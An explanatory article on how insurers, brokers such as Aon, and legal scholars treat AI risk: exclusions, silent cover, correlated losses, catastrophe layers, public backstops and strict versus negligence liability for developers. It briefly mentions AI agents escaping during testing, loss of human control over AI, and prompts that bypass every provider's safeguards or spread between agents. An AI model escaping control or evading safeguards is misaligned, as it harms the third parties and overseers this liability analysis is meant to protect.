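# Aon, the insurability of advanced AI risk, and liability as a means of governance

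## How do Aon and the insurance market treat AI risk?

Companies that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) can cause losses with it. A chatbot may promise a customer a nonexistent discount, a hiring tool may turn away older applicants, and a flaw in a widely used model may damage thousands of businesses in the same week. Liability law decides who bears these losses, and insurance spreads the cost over many buyers. Since 2025, insurers have begun to rewrite their policies to account for AI, and Aon, one of the world's largest insurance brokers, has warned that AI could cause many insured losses at once. Legal scholars and policymakers have asked whether liability, backed by insurance, could make the developers of the most capable models more careful.

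### Pooling, premiums and liability

Insurance works by pooling risks. If 1,000 companies each face a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million, no company knows whether it will have a loss, but the group can expect about ten a year, totaling $10 million. An insurer that charges each company a $13,000 premium collects $13 million, pays the expected claims and keeps the rest for expenses, profit and bad years. If the losses are independent, a year with 20 or more claims happens less than once in two centuries, and the insurer holds capital to cover it. This works only if the insurer has enough data to estimate the 1% and the losses do not happen together. A single cause that hit all 1,000 companies would cost $1 billion, against $13 million in premiums. Insurability is the degree to which insurers can price and carry a risk at a premium that buyers will pay.

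A broker advises insurance buyers and arranges their cover with insurers, but does not carry the risk itself. The insurer collects the premium, pays the claims, and pays a reinsurer, which insures insurers, to take on part of the risk. Aon, a broker of both insurance and reinsurance, estimated the capital of the world's reinsurers at $735 billion in June 2025. That capital also has to cover losses from hurricanes and earthquakes.

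Much of the dispute over AI concerns liability insurance, which pays when the policyholder is legally liable for harm to someone else. Businesses buy several kinds. Commercial general liability insurance covers injury, property damage and certain wrongs such as defamation in advertising. Errors and omissions insurance, also called professional liability, covers faulty services and advice. Directors and officers insurance protects a company's leaders against claims over how they ran it. Cyber insurance covers data breaches and computer attacks. Each policy has a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay.

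Whether the policyholder is liable depends largely on tort law, which lets an injured person sue whoever caused the injury. Under negligence, the injured person must prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability they only need to prove the harm and its cause. Suppose a company's AI agent, a system that carries out tasks instead of only answering questions, wipes a customer's records. In a negligence case, the customer has to show that the company did less than a careful company would have done, which might include testing the agent on a copy of the data. Under strict liability, the company owes the money even if it took every sensible precaution, so the insurer has more successful claims to pay. But negligence also creates uncertainty until courts settle what counts as reasonable care with AI.

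### Aon's position

Kevin Kalinich, who leads Aon's work on intangible assets such as data and intellectual property, testified before a subcommittee of the Senate banking committee on July 30, 2025. In *Testimony of Kevin Kalinich* (2025), he argued that many AI losses resemble older ones, so insurers can use loss records from cyber or employment cover. For some AI losses, however, insurers have too few records to price with confidence. His examples range from deepfakes and the false statements of language models to faults in autonomous robots and the misuse of AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. He also said that economic disruption from AI could leave insurers with "unquantifiable aggregate exposures", which existing structures can hardly price or reinsure.

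He asked for a national, principles-based framework for AI regulation, with room for the states to experiment. He wanted it to include the safety principles from a model bulletin on insurers' own use of AI, which the association of state insurance commissioners adopted in 2023. He also wanted model state laws or regulatory sandboxes (supervised trials) for new AI insurance products, and more openness about what goes into AI models and what comes out, so that underwriters, who decide which risks an insurer accepts and at what price, can judge them. The framework would help brokers hold clients to minimum standards of keeping an inventory of AI tools, assigning ownership of them and auditing their performance.

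Kalinich's model for good policy was the SAFETY Act of 2002, in which Congress limited the liability of companies that sell anti-terrorism technology. He contrasted it with the EU's AI Act, which critics call too burdensome. In his testimony, he asked for neither compulsory insurance nor a government backstop, which is a public commitment to pay losses above what private insurance covers. "Clear" liability modeled on the SAFETY Act would partly mean less liability, which would suit both the insurers who pay claims and the technology companies among Aon's clients.

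Later in 2025, Kalinich gave the *Financial Times* a comparison that other outlets repeated. According to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*, insurers can bear one $400 million loss, but not a mistake at a single AI provider that triggers 1,000 or even 10,000 claims at once. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* describes him comparing a $400 million or $500 million loss from one company's misfiring agent with a thousand simultaneous losses from an upstream failure. Neither article gives the size of each correlated claim. If each were $400 million, a thousand would total $400 billion, more than half of the reinsurance capital that Aon counted, and ten thousand would total $4 trillion. The numbers are best read as an illustration of accumulation risk, the risk that one event produces claims on many policies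 at once, and not as an estimate.

To its clients Aon has sounded calmer. In Aon's *AI Risk 2026*, a guide for business leaders, the market is "not responding with broad exclusions or sharp retrenchment", and capacity remains available under closer scrutiny. Aon describes three approaches among insurers:

- Some add exclusions or clarifications case by case, mostly where they see the exposure as severe or poorly understood. An exclusion is a clause that removes a named risk from a policy.
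- Some write affirmative coverage, which names AI risk expressly, into existing cyber, professional, media or employment policies.
- Some sell stand-alone AI policies, clear in scope and small in scale.

Even so, Aon warns in the guide that some clauses that look like clarifications remove cover the client already had, and that some endorsements (amendments to a policy) offered as new protection also add new exclusions.

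In July 2026 Aon began selling its AI Risk Diagnostic, which Rosanes (2026) describes in *Aon's AI diagnostic targets the governance gap insurers are watching*. It scores the maturity of a company's AI governance and controls, and maps where AI creates new risks or increases existing ones. The client gets heat maps, a list of gaps and prioritized recommendations. The sales argument rests on a finding by Willis, a rival broker, that firms without documented AI governance now face denials of coverage at renewal. A good score may well help a client get coverage, but only claims data could show whether companies with good scores later have fewer AI losses.

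Concern about many losses at once remains. Tracy-Lee Kus, who heads Aon's Global Broking Centre, told a London conference in April 2026 that the cyber insurance market "has not yet built the infrastructure" for systemic and catastrophic events, according to Insurance Times. In November, Aon warned that growing reliance on AI could expose insurers to a new generation of systemic risks, and pointed to failures at major technology providers (Visavadia, 2026, *Aon warns AI failures could expose insurers to systemic losses*).

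Brokers typically earn either a commission, which is a percentage of the premium, or a fee from the client, and large brokers also sell consulting. Aon therefore gains when clients buy more cover or a diagnostic, while insurers pay the claims. The most profitable advice for Aon is that the danger is serious, that existing policies have gaps, and that cover is available to clients who prepare. *AI Risk 2026* contains much the same advice. The advice may still be right, since a broker that places useless cover will lose clients, but what insurers do is better evidence, because their own money is at stake.

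### What insurers have done

The *Financial Times* reported late in 2025 that three large American insurers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley, had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from corporate policies. Berkley's proposed wording, the broadest of the three, would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Tom's Hardware notes that this would apply even where AI is only a minor part of a product. An insurer could then refuse a claim over a badly designed machine because the manufacturer had used a chatbot while designing it. AIG told Illinois regulators that claims over generative AI would probably increase, but a spokesperson said the company had "no plans to implement" its exclusions for now, according to Wilkins in *Insurance Companies Are Terrified to Cover AI*. Filing gives an insurer the option to exclude AI risks later, and costs it little until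 it starts turning customers away.

Standard wording matters more for the market as a whole, because many insurers do not draft their own. In the United States, much of it comes from ISO, a unit of the data company Verisk. Since January 2026, an ISO form has let insurers exclude bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury arising from generative AI from standard general liability policies, as Rosanes reports in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Those are the main harms such a policy covers. The form is optional, and an insurer that does not use it keeps whatever AI exposure the old wording carries.

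Other insurers have set narrower restrictions. Tom's Hardware reports that QBE extended cover to fines under the EU's AI Act, but only up to 2.5% of the insured limit, so a $10 million policy would pay at most $250,000 towards a fine. Chubb agreed to cover certain AI incidents but excluded events that could affect many policyholders at once, which writes Kalinich's distinction into the contract. Mosaic, a specialist insurer, covers some software that contains AI but not the risks of large language models such as ChatGPT, because it finds their output too unpredictable to underwrite. By contrast, Rosanes reports that CFC is adding wording that explicitly covers AI risks to its technology, professional and cyber policies.

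The stand-alone products come mostly from newer or specialist sellers. Aon names Armilla, Munich Re's AiSure, AXA XL, Vouch and Testudo, whose policies cover models that underperform or invent facts, disputes over training data, regulatory failures, and attacks that poison a model's data or manipulate its prompts. Armilla writes policies at Lloyd's of London on behalf of backers that include Chaucer, Axis Capital, Swiss Re and Greenlight Re, and does not carry the risk on its own balance sheet, according to Araullo (2026), in *AI coverage gaps widen as reinsurers play catchup, Lockton Re warns*. Testudo's chief executive, George Lewin-Smith, told S&P Global that he expects AI to affect every line of insurance and wants to be in the market early. Aon calls the capacity limited and the cover narrow, and Kalinich told the Senate in 2025 that the limits were too small for larger clients.

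Silent coverage is exposure under a policy that neither expressly includes nor excludes a risk, so the insurer may owe for losses it never priced. Arup, a British engineering firm, lost HK$200 million (about $25 million) in 2024 when an employee transferred the money to fraudsters who had used deepfake video calls to pose as its executives. Rosanes observes that a claim like this could fall under crime, cyber or social-engineering cover, and that the parties would probably argue over whether the transfer was voluntary. If no policy mentions deepfakes, each insurer can argue that another should pay.

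The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a San Francisco firm that certifies and insures AI agents, estimates that more than 90% of the exposure from agents is still silent. The figure comes from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report that Kalinich co-wrote. Critics in the industry have pointed out that AIUC sells the alternative to silent cover. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) describes a September 2026 think-tank report that took a different approach and reached a similar view, finding that most insurers were silent on AI and that the market had no clear standard.

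Willis's research, which covered only professional liability, found that insurers moved from silence on AI to either explicit AI terms or absolute exclusions between January 2025 and January 2026. This appears to conflict with AIUC's figure, but that figure also includes cyber, general liability, and directors and officers policies. The two findings can both be true if professional liability insurers changed their policies first, which would make sense, since a wrong answer from a chatbot is most obviously a professional error.

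Aon's statement that there are no broad exclusions is therefore fairly accurate for the market as a whole, but too optimistic for a consultancy or software firm renewing its professional cover. It also leaves out insurers who narrow their cover without adding a new clause. Lawyers at Fenwick describe insurers doing this through existing limitations and stricter readings, so the policyholder finds out only when making a claim. Kalinich had already reported tighter terms in 2025, including some errors and omissions policies that excluded claims over decisions made "solely or materially" by algorithms.

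Some observers expect the exclusions to lead to a new market. Gretchen Hoff Varner, a lawyer quoted in Covington's *Who is liable when artificial intelligence makes mistakes* (2026), compares the exclusions to insurers' first response to cyber threats and sees them as "an opportunity to sell more". Insurers were first exposed to cyber risk through policies that didn't mention it, then excluded it, and later sold separate coverage for it.

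The Geneva Association, a research body whose members are insurers, distinguishes between the liability that technology providers face when their tools harm a business customer and the losses that firms suffer when they use AI in their own operations. Businesses appear to want cover for AI risks. In October 2025 the association published a survey of 600 corporate insurance decision-makers in six major markets, and more than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, TechInformed reports. Aon cites the same research for a slightly different claim, that more than 90% regard AI incidents as a material concern and expect insurance products to evolve. Both claims are about interest in cover, but a market also needs buyers who will pay the premiums that insurers ask.

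One reason for the appetite, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, is that business customers routinely refuse suppliers who cannot prove they have insurance, so for many firms an uninsurable activity is in effect forbidden. Adoption has not slowed so far, though. Aon cites a McKinsey figure that 88% of organizations used AI in at least one business function in 2025. Silent policies may be part of the explanation, since a company whose old policy has no AI exclusion can still show a certificate of insurance.

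### What OpenAI and Anthropic carry

The companies that train the most capable models have a harder time finding cover than the businesses that use them. OpenAI, working with Aon, had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to Dey (2025), who summarized a *Financial Times* report for Reuters. One person familiar with the matter said the true amount was significantly lower. All the newspaper's sources agreed that the cover fell far short of what OpenAI could lose in the multibillion-dollar lawsuits over its training data. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) calls Aon the insurer, but Aon is a broker that places cover with insurers, who bear the risk. Kalinich, who as a broker would earn by placing such cover, told the *Financial Times* that the sector broadly lacks "enough capacity" for model providers.

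OpenAI considered setting aside investors' money instead, possibly in a captive, an insurer that a business owns to insure itself. A captive imposes some discipline because it holds reserves apart from the operating budget. But it transfers no risk to anyone else unless it buys reinsurance, and the parent bears any loss larger than the captive's reserves.

Anthropic has already had a loss on that scale, from an ordinary commercial dispute rather than a catastrophe. In September 2025 a federal judge gave preliminary approval to its $1.5 billion settlement with authors whose books it had used. That is five times the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. Dey reports that Anthropic was drawing partly on its own funds for potential settlements. A year later Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, noted from the company's prospectus that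 insurance had not fully paid for the settlement.

The prospectus is part of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before offering shares to the public. Anthropic warns that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers also lists rising costs for directors and officers cover, as well as uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. Companies write such risk factors to protect themselves against later shareholder suits and tend to list everything that might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. Its point about capacity matches what Kalinich had said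 a year earlier from the insurance side.

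## Can correlated and catastrophic AI losses be insured?

Anthropic's warning that insurers may lack the capacity for a severe AI incident is about the size of the loss, but size is only one of the things that make a risk hard to insure. Insurance scholars often start from criteria that Berliner set out in 1982. Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, the Geneva Association report that contains the customer survey, use a version with nine:

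- Losses happen by chance.
- Insurers could survive the largest possible loss.
- The average loss is moderate.
- Losses are frequent enough, among enough similar policyholders, for insurers to estimate them.
- The buyer does not know far more about the risk than the insurer.
- The premium covers claims and costs, and buyers can afford it.
- The limits are high enough to be worth buying.
- The cover is consistent with public policy.
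- The cover is legal.

Jia and colleagues grade generative AI worst on three criteria for insurability: the largest possible loss, the average loss and the gap in knowledge between buyer and insurer. Faulty code from a model could disrupt services across industries. An insurer also can't easily check how a business looks after its models, and a business may take less care once it is insured, which insurers call moral hazard. The businesses that most want cover may also be the worst risks, since firms in the survey that had suffered severe AI failures showed more demand for insurance. Jia and colleagues call their grading subjective, and it covers only the risks to businesses, not those to society.

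Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce the list to six criteria, one of which is that losses are independent of each other. They judge that false output from a language model meets all six. When a model shared by thousands of businesses fails, the failure is still random and unintentional, and its probability can be partly assessed. But the losses are not independent, they have no clear upper bound, and no buyer would pay the premium needed to cover them.

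These two risks are more similar than their grades indicate. False answers are independent only while the model stays the same. If an update makes the model worse at one kind of question, every business that relies on it for such questions starts making the same mistake around the same time.

### Why correlation defeats pooling

Suppose an insurer sells n policies. The yearly loss on each has a standard deviation of s, which measures how far it typically strays from its average. The correlation between any two policies is r, which is 0 if their losses are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. The variance of the insurer's total losses, which is the square of their standard deviation, is then

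n·s²·[1 + (n − 1)r]

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. The standard deviation of each policy's annual loss, s, is about $99,500. The insurer expects to pay $100 million a year, however correlated the losses are.

| How the losses are related | Expected losses per year | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Independent (r = 0) | $100 million | about $10 million |
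| Slightly correlated (r = 0.01) | $100 million | about $100 million |
| One shared failure triggers every claim (r = 1) | $100 million | about $1 billion |

In the last case the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in one year out of a hundred.

The middle row matters most in practice because a correlation of 0.01 is small enough to miss in the data but still multiplies the standard deviation by ten, since each policy is paired with 9,999 others. Selling more policies doesn't help much. The standard deviation per policy would shrink toward zero as the insurer grew if losses were independent, but correlation keeps it from falling below s times the square root of r. Here that is about $10,000, as much as the expected loss on the policy. An insurer with ten million customers would face nearly the same uncertainty per customer as one with ten thousand.

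The bottom row shows why the premium becomes unaffordable. The insurer needs access to $10 billion at all times. If investors want an annual return 5 percentage points above what safe investments earn, the capital alone costs $500 million a year, five times the expected claims.

Very different risks can also have the same correlation. Regulators typically require enough capital for the worst year in 200. If the 10,000 losses are independent, that year costs less than $130 million. If r is 0.01 because the chance of a claim varies from year to year, it costs roughly $500 million under a standard model. But r would also be about 0.01 if the claims were independent except for one failure every 10,000 years that triggered all of them at once. The worst year in 200 would still cost less than $130 million, so the insurer could pass the regulator's test while exposed to a $10 billion loss.

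Actuaries have long had the mathematics to model correlated and catastrophic losses. According to *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), they lack the data to set the parameters for AI, so they have to borrow from cloud outages and software supply-chain failures. Insurers can sometimes price a risk well without much data. Nuclear insurers did so by the 1970s, with very few accidents to learn from, because their engineers inspected the plants and modeled how they could fail. This approach may be harder to use for AI, because reactors change slowly, while the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete has been doubling about every four months.

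### Three sizes of loss

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, July 2026) separates the AI losses that private insurers can carry from those they can't. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the insurer AIUC. Three of the 37 authors work for Aon, though not every author endorses every claim.

Trout and colleagues expect private insurers to handle everyday failures, such as an invented refund policy, leaked customer data or a deleted code base. There are enough customers to pool these risks, and insurers can exclude losses that start with the model provider. Coverage limits are now in the tens of millions of dollars. Trout and colleagues think cover could reach billions by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. This forecast serves AIUC's commercial interests.

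They expect limited private cover for catastrophes below about $50 billion, such as the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, when a security company's faulty software update crashed computers around the world and cost the United States tens of billions of dollars. They expect almost none for catastrophes above $50 billion, which include AI-enabled bioterrorism, the collapse of critical infrastructure and the loss of human control over AI systems. For comparison, they put the US cost of the September 11 attacks at about $150 billion and that of COVID-19 at about $20 trillion.

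The $50 billion threshold is a rule of thumb. It is only about 7% of the reinsurance capital Aon counted, but no reinsurer would risk all its capital on one new type of risk. The threshold also refers to all losses, while insurers would pay only the insured part.

How much AI risk falls into each layer depends on how often things go wrong, how bad the worst cases are and how many businesses they hit at once. Trout and colleagues cite a figure from Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm, that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of deployments. This measures how much businesses depend on the same providers, not how often a shared failure would cause losses. Trout and colleagues also point out that each provider runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from another provider.

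A backup helps against an outage, but less against a weakness that all models share, such as a prompt that bypasses every provider's safeguards or a malicious instruction that spreads from agent to agent. Researchers have demonstrated such attacks, though none had caused a major loss by July 2026. A backup does not help against a court ruling that makes every user of AI liable for something new. Unexpected changes in legal doctrine helped bring American liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

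According to the report, incidents seem to be growing more slowly than usage. AIUC built an index of incidents from press reports, lawsuits and disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, and an index of usage from user numbers, messages, computation and business spending. From 2023 to 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while usage grew by about 350% a year, so incidents per unit of usage fell by about 80% over the period. Incidents per unit of usage also fell in 44 of 45 variants of the analysis that left out one or two data sources.

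Trout and colleagues acknowledge the weaknesses in their evidence. They have three yearly data points, some of the 2023 figures are missing, and companies have reasons to hide their failures. The incident index also counts blocked attempts and unproven lawsuits alongside actual harm. The only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and its daily messages 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell only about 12%. Better detection may have inflated the number of actions, so the true improvement could be larger. Even so, an insurer's payouts depend on the total number of incidents rather than the rate per message, and the incident index nearly quadrupled over the two years.

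As evidence that the worst losses are growing, they cite a series of cases. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025 a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google over false AI search results that it blamed for tens of millions of dollars in lost contracts, and families were bringing wrongful death suits against AI companies. The trend is plausible, since people now trust AI with more important work. But a few prominent lawsuits, most of them undecided, cannot show how the whole distribution of losses is changing, and the authors acknowledge that their incident ratio doesn't either.

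They also describe a scenario in which an AI disaster causes about $100 billion in direct damage, then several trillion dollars in lost US economic output over five years as insurers withdraw cover, businesses stop adopting AI, regulators impose restrictions and investors pull out. They attach no probability to it. Part of this happened after September 11, when insurers excluded terrorism, borrowers could not meet the insurance terms of their loans, and large construction projects stopped until the government stepped in. By their own figures, however, the destruction of life and property in those attacks came to about $56 billion, and the total cost was less than three times that. In the AI scenario, the total would have to be at least twenty times the direct damage. That could happen if a large part of the economy depended on AI, but September 11 is weak evidence for a multiple of that size.

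### Who could pay above the private layer

A pandemic that someone started with the help of AI could cost as much as COVID-19. Trout and colleagues put COVID-19's direct health losses in the United States alone at over $10 trillion. That is about 14 times the capital of the world's reinsurers. Trout and colleagues suggest several ways to pay for losses that exceed private coverage.

One option is an industry mutual, a nonprofit insurer owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would insure one another, as American nuclear utilities do through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited. Members of that mutual must also belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects their plants. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes how, when one utility did not heed the institute's warnings, the institute shared them with the utility's board and the federal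 regulator, and the chief executive lost his job. Trout attributes the institute's power partly to the constant threat of government regulation, which an AI mutual might not have behind it.

An AI mutual would also have only five or six members, too few to pool risk well. A disaster at one would hurt the revenue and share prices of the others just when they had to pay for it. The mutual might cover a catastrophe of a few billion dollars, but it could pay only a small fraction of a pandemic's cost.

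Catastrophe bonds raise money from investors outside the insurance industry. The investors put money in a trust and receive a high rate of interest, but if a defined disaster occurs, some or all of the money is used to pay claims. *Interconnected systemic risks highlight need to expand ILS capacity* (Willard, 2026) reports that Swiss Re's research institute and the London School of Economics have called for more capacity in securities of this kind, partly because AI opens new routes for systemic risk. Swiss Re also manages such investments for others.

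Catastrophe bonds still supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover, the nearest comparable market. Leung and colleagues explain that nobody has issued one for AI because there is no agreed measure of an AI failure. A hurricane bond can pay out when the wind reaches a certain speed, but an AI outage or a withdrawn model may bear little relation to what insurers owe. The obstacle to covering a pandemic is simpler. The full sum has to be in the trust beforehand, and nobody will set aside $10 trillion for an event that may never happen.

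The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combines private and public money for nuclear accidents. Trout and colleagues describe three tiers:

1. Ordinary insurers pay roughly the first $500 million.
2. The nuclear industry as a whole pays up to about $13 billion more.
3. The government covers losses beyond that.

The Price-Anderson Act caps the nuclear industry's liability at the maximum insurance available, according to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025). A similar scheme for AI would be affordable, since $13 billion split among five developers is $2.6 billion each. But if a pandemic caused $10 trillion in losses, the two private tiers would cover only about 0.14% of them, and taxpayers would cover the rest.

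The parties would also argue over whether the scheme applied. A reactor accident happens at a known site and leaves measurable radiation, but if a group built a virus with advice from a chatbot, some textbooks and a skilled technician, someone would have to decide whether the AI had contributed enough for the scheme to apply. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) says the definition of an "AI incident" is likely to cause disputes, even though it treats governments as the only reliable payer once claims exceed private capacity.

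After September 11, Congress created a federal backstop for terrorism insurance, which persuaded insurers to return to the market. Trout and colleagues call it a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has created moral hazard, because insurers and their customers have less reason to reduce a risk that taxpayers carry. Leung and colleagues would want a backstop for AI to include deductibles and leave insurers with a share of the losses. They consider it the least likely of their options to arrive soon, because no disaster has yet created enough pressure for one.

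In a pandemic, a government could at least borrow and tax on the necessary scale. But this type of backstop supports insurers, and most of the harm would fall on people with no coverage for it. The terrorism program may be more useful as a source of estimates. The government has insurers price hypothetical attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks, which would cost little and could be done before any disaster.

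*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government itself insure developers and charge them for the risk they create. Any developer that trains a model above a certain level of computation would pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate the harm from various disasters, and regularly surveyed experts would estimate their probability. If the experts gave a training run a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion pandemic, the fee for that risk would be $1 billion. At one in 100,000, it would be $100 million. Nuclear operators, by contrast, paid the government a fee based only on the plant's power output, so running the plant more safely did not reduce the fee.

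Trout's proposal depends on the survey. He wants to include the developers, who know the most about their models but also have the strongest reason to understate the danger. He would therefore ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and make sure that most respondents are independent. To encourage honesty, he would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. It asks people for their own answer and for a prediction of what others will answer, then pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. In theory, respondents can expect to earn the most by answering honestly if they expect most others to do the same. But the method can't correct a mistake that the whole field shares, and Trout agrees that it needs more testing.

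The fees would never add up to enough to cover the cost of a pandemic. A hundred runs at $1 billion would bring in 1% of that cost, and Trout would spend the money on safety research, with larger public contributions to projects that many developers support. He acknowledges that the program would work mainly as a tax on dangerous training runs.

Insurance could not compensate anyone after human extinction, so it could help only by making extinction less likely. Catastrophe bonds would not do this, because investors who expected to be dead wouldn't care about losing their principal, and bond prices would therefore ignore the risk. The members of a mutual, and companies under a liability cap or a federal backstop, have a financial reason to prevent a disaster only if they would survive to pay for it. Their inspectors might still reduce the chance of extinction by preventing smaller accidents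 with the same causes, which is the most that Trout and colleagues hope for.

Only Trout's fee could put a price on extinction, because the government collects it in advance, but the fee would be hard to set. At $10 million per life, close to the values US agencies use, eight billion deaths come to $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would mean an $80 billion fee for a single training run, and experts cannot reliably tell one in a million from one in ten million. Depending on who was surveyed, the fee would either amount to a ban or be a minor expense.

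### Why "uninsurable" does not simply mean "very dangerous"

Insurers avoid some modest AI risks. Companies that exaggerate their use of AI to investors have trouble getting cover because liability insurance has never paid for deliberate lies. Employees who use AI tools without permission raise a similar problem. An agent that can read private data, take in text from strangers and send messages is open to data theft by design, so Leung and colleagues recommend that its owner remove one of those abilities before looking for insurance. They also treat exclusions as business decisions rather than proof that a risk is uninsurable, since other insurers often cover the same loss.

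Insurance cover also does not match how often harms occur. A companion paper compares insurance products with 3,054 public AI incidents. Seven products covered the gradual decline of a model's accuracy, which appeared in none of the incidents, while only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent type. Public incidents are a poor measure of cost, and a slow loss of accuracy rarely makes the news, but the mismatch suggests that insurers choose risks they can define and measure.

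Dangerous activities can be insurable. Private insurers cover nuclear plants because the law caps what they might owe and their engineers can inspect the reactors. A shared AI outage that cost a million businesses $50,000 each would reach the $50 billion threshold without killing anyone. By contrast, an ordinary policy could pay the claim if a chatbot contributed to one death. Extinction would be uninsurable even if its probability were one in a billion, so the lack of cover for it is not evidence of how likely it is.

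## Would liability and compulsory insurance make AI developers more careful?

A developer with $5 billion to lose has the same financial reason to prevent a $10 billion disaster as a $10 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, meaning it cannot pay the damages a court could award. Damages beyond what it can pay do not deter it, and insurance helps only up to limits far below the cost of the worst AI disasters.

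Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes to make developers pay for catastrophic risks in advance, through lawsuits over smaller accidents. He set out the idea in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, an article due to appear in 2027 as *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. His argument has four steps:

1. Advanced AI puts third parties at risk, and developers do not bear the cost.
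2. Victims will often be unable to prove negligence.
3. No court could make a developer pay for the worst harms, because nobody would be left to sue, the courts would have stopped working, or the damages would exceed what the developer and its insurers own.
4. Courts or legislatures should therefore apply strict liability, and award punitive damages (damages on top of compensation, to punish or deter) when an accident could easily have been much worse.

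### Risks and benefits to third parties

Weil compares AI development to driving. Drivers who must pay for the injuries they cause have a reason to slow down, and sometimes to stay at home. He told Filan (2024), in *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, that a developer that doubts its model is safe should likewise want to wait six months for better tools. Developers, who know most about their models, would have to find out which precautions work, so the government would not need to know.

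Ketan Ramakrishnan of Yale Law School agrees that developers put third parties at risk, but points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that they also benefit third parties. A freely available model that finds security flaws may help some attackers but more defenders. Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the attacks and receive nothing for the defense, so it might withhold a model that does more good than harm. In a negligence case, a court can weigh the benefits. This objection to strict liability is weaker for accidents that benefit nobody outside the company, such as an agent escaping during testing.

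Strict liability may also cost the public more than it saves. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that many injured people already have health insurance. If the developer's liability insurance covers the same injury, the public pays for two policies, one of them through higher prices for AI products. Strict liability would greatly increase this double coverage, and the people it protects would be worse off unless the gain in safety exceeded the extra cost. Geistfeld's argument applies better to everyday injuries than to a catastrophe, which few people's own policies would cover.

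In *The limits of liability* (2024), Weil acknowledges that liability alone is a poor tool for providing public goods. Safety research that every developer can use for free is an example, since the company that pays for it gets only part of the benefit.

### Can victims prove negligence?

Weil gives two reasons why victims often could not win a negligence claim. Some failures come from behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, so a court cannot name a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. A victim must also show that the developer's carelessness caused the injury. If the developer skipped a safety test, the victim has to show that the test would have prevented the harm, which is difficult when nobody can trace what happened inside the model.

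Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent. In 2014 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He found no case in which an AI developer argued in its defense that its model's behavior was impossible to predict. When the estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over its chatbot, the company answered that it had tested the model thoroughly. Courts also relax the requirement to prove causation when it would defeat a whole class of plausible claims. For instance, if a manufacturer failed to warn of a danger, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded a warning.

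Ramakrishnan would go further and have courts let juries infer negligence, without more evidence, when a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a human did it. His defense of negligence therefore rests partly on changes that courts may not make. The early lawsuits also mostly concern chatbots and vulnerable users, where it is easy to name a missing precaution, such as watching for signs of distress. That would be harder if an agent caused damage in a way nobody had thought to test for.

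Strict liability has legal obstacles too. Courts could impose it by treating AI development as an "abnormally dangerous activity", a category that includes blasting. One factor they consider is how uncommon the activity is, and Ramakrishnan expects that as capable models spread, it will become harder to argue that AI development is uncommon. A legislature could instead impose strict liability by statute.

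### When the developer cannot pay

Ramakrishnan's main economic objection is that strict liability deters a developer less than negligence liability does when a disaster would bankrupt the developer. Suppose a developer can release a model in a way that risks $1 trillion of damage, or in a more profitable way that risks $5 trillion with the same probability. If the developer owns less than $1 trillion, strict liability gives it no reason to choose the safer release. Under negligence, a jury might find that a developer that chose the safer release took reasonable care, and the developer would then owe nothing.

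He also gives a more detailed example, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below follow from his numbers.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected loss under strict liability | Cost if courts accept the program as reasonable care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | n/a |
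| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $10 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million |

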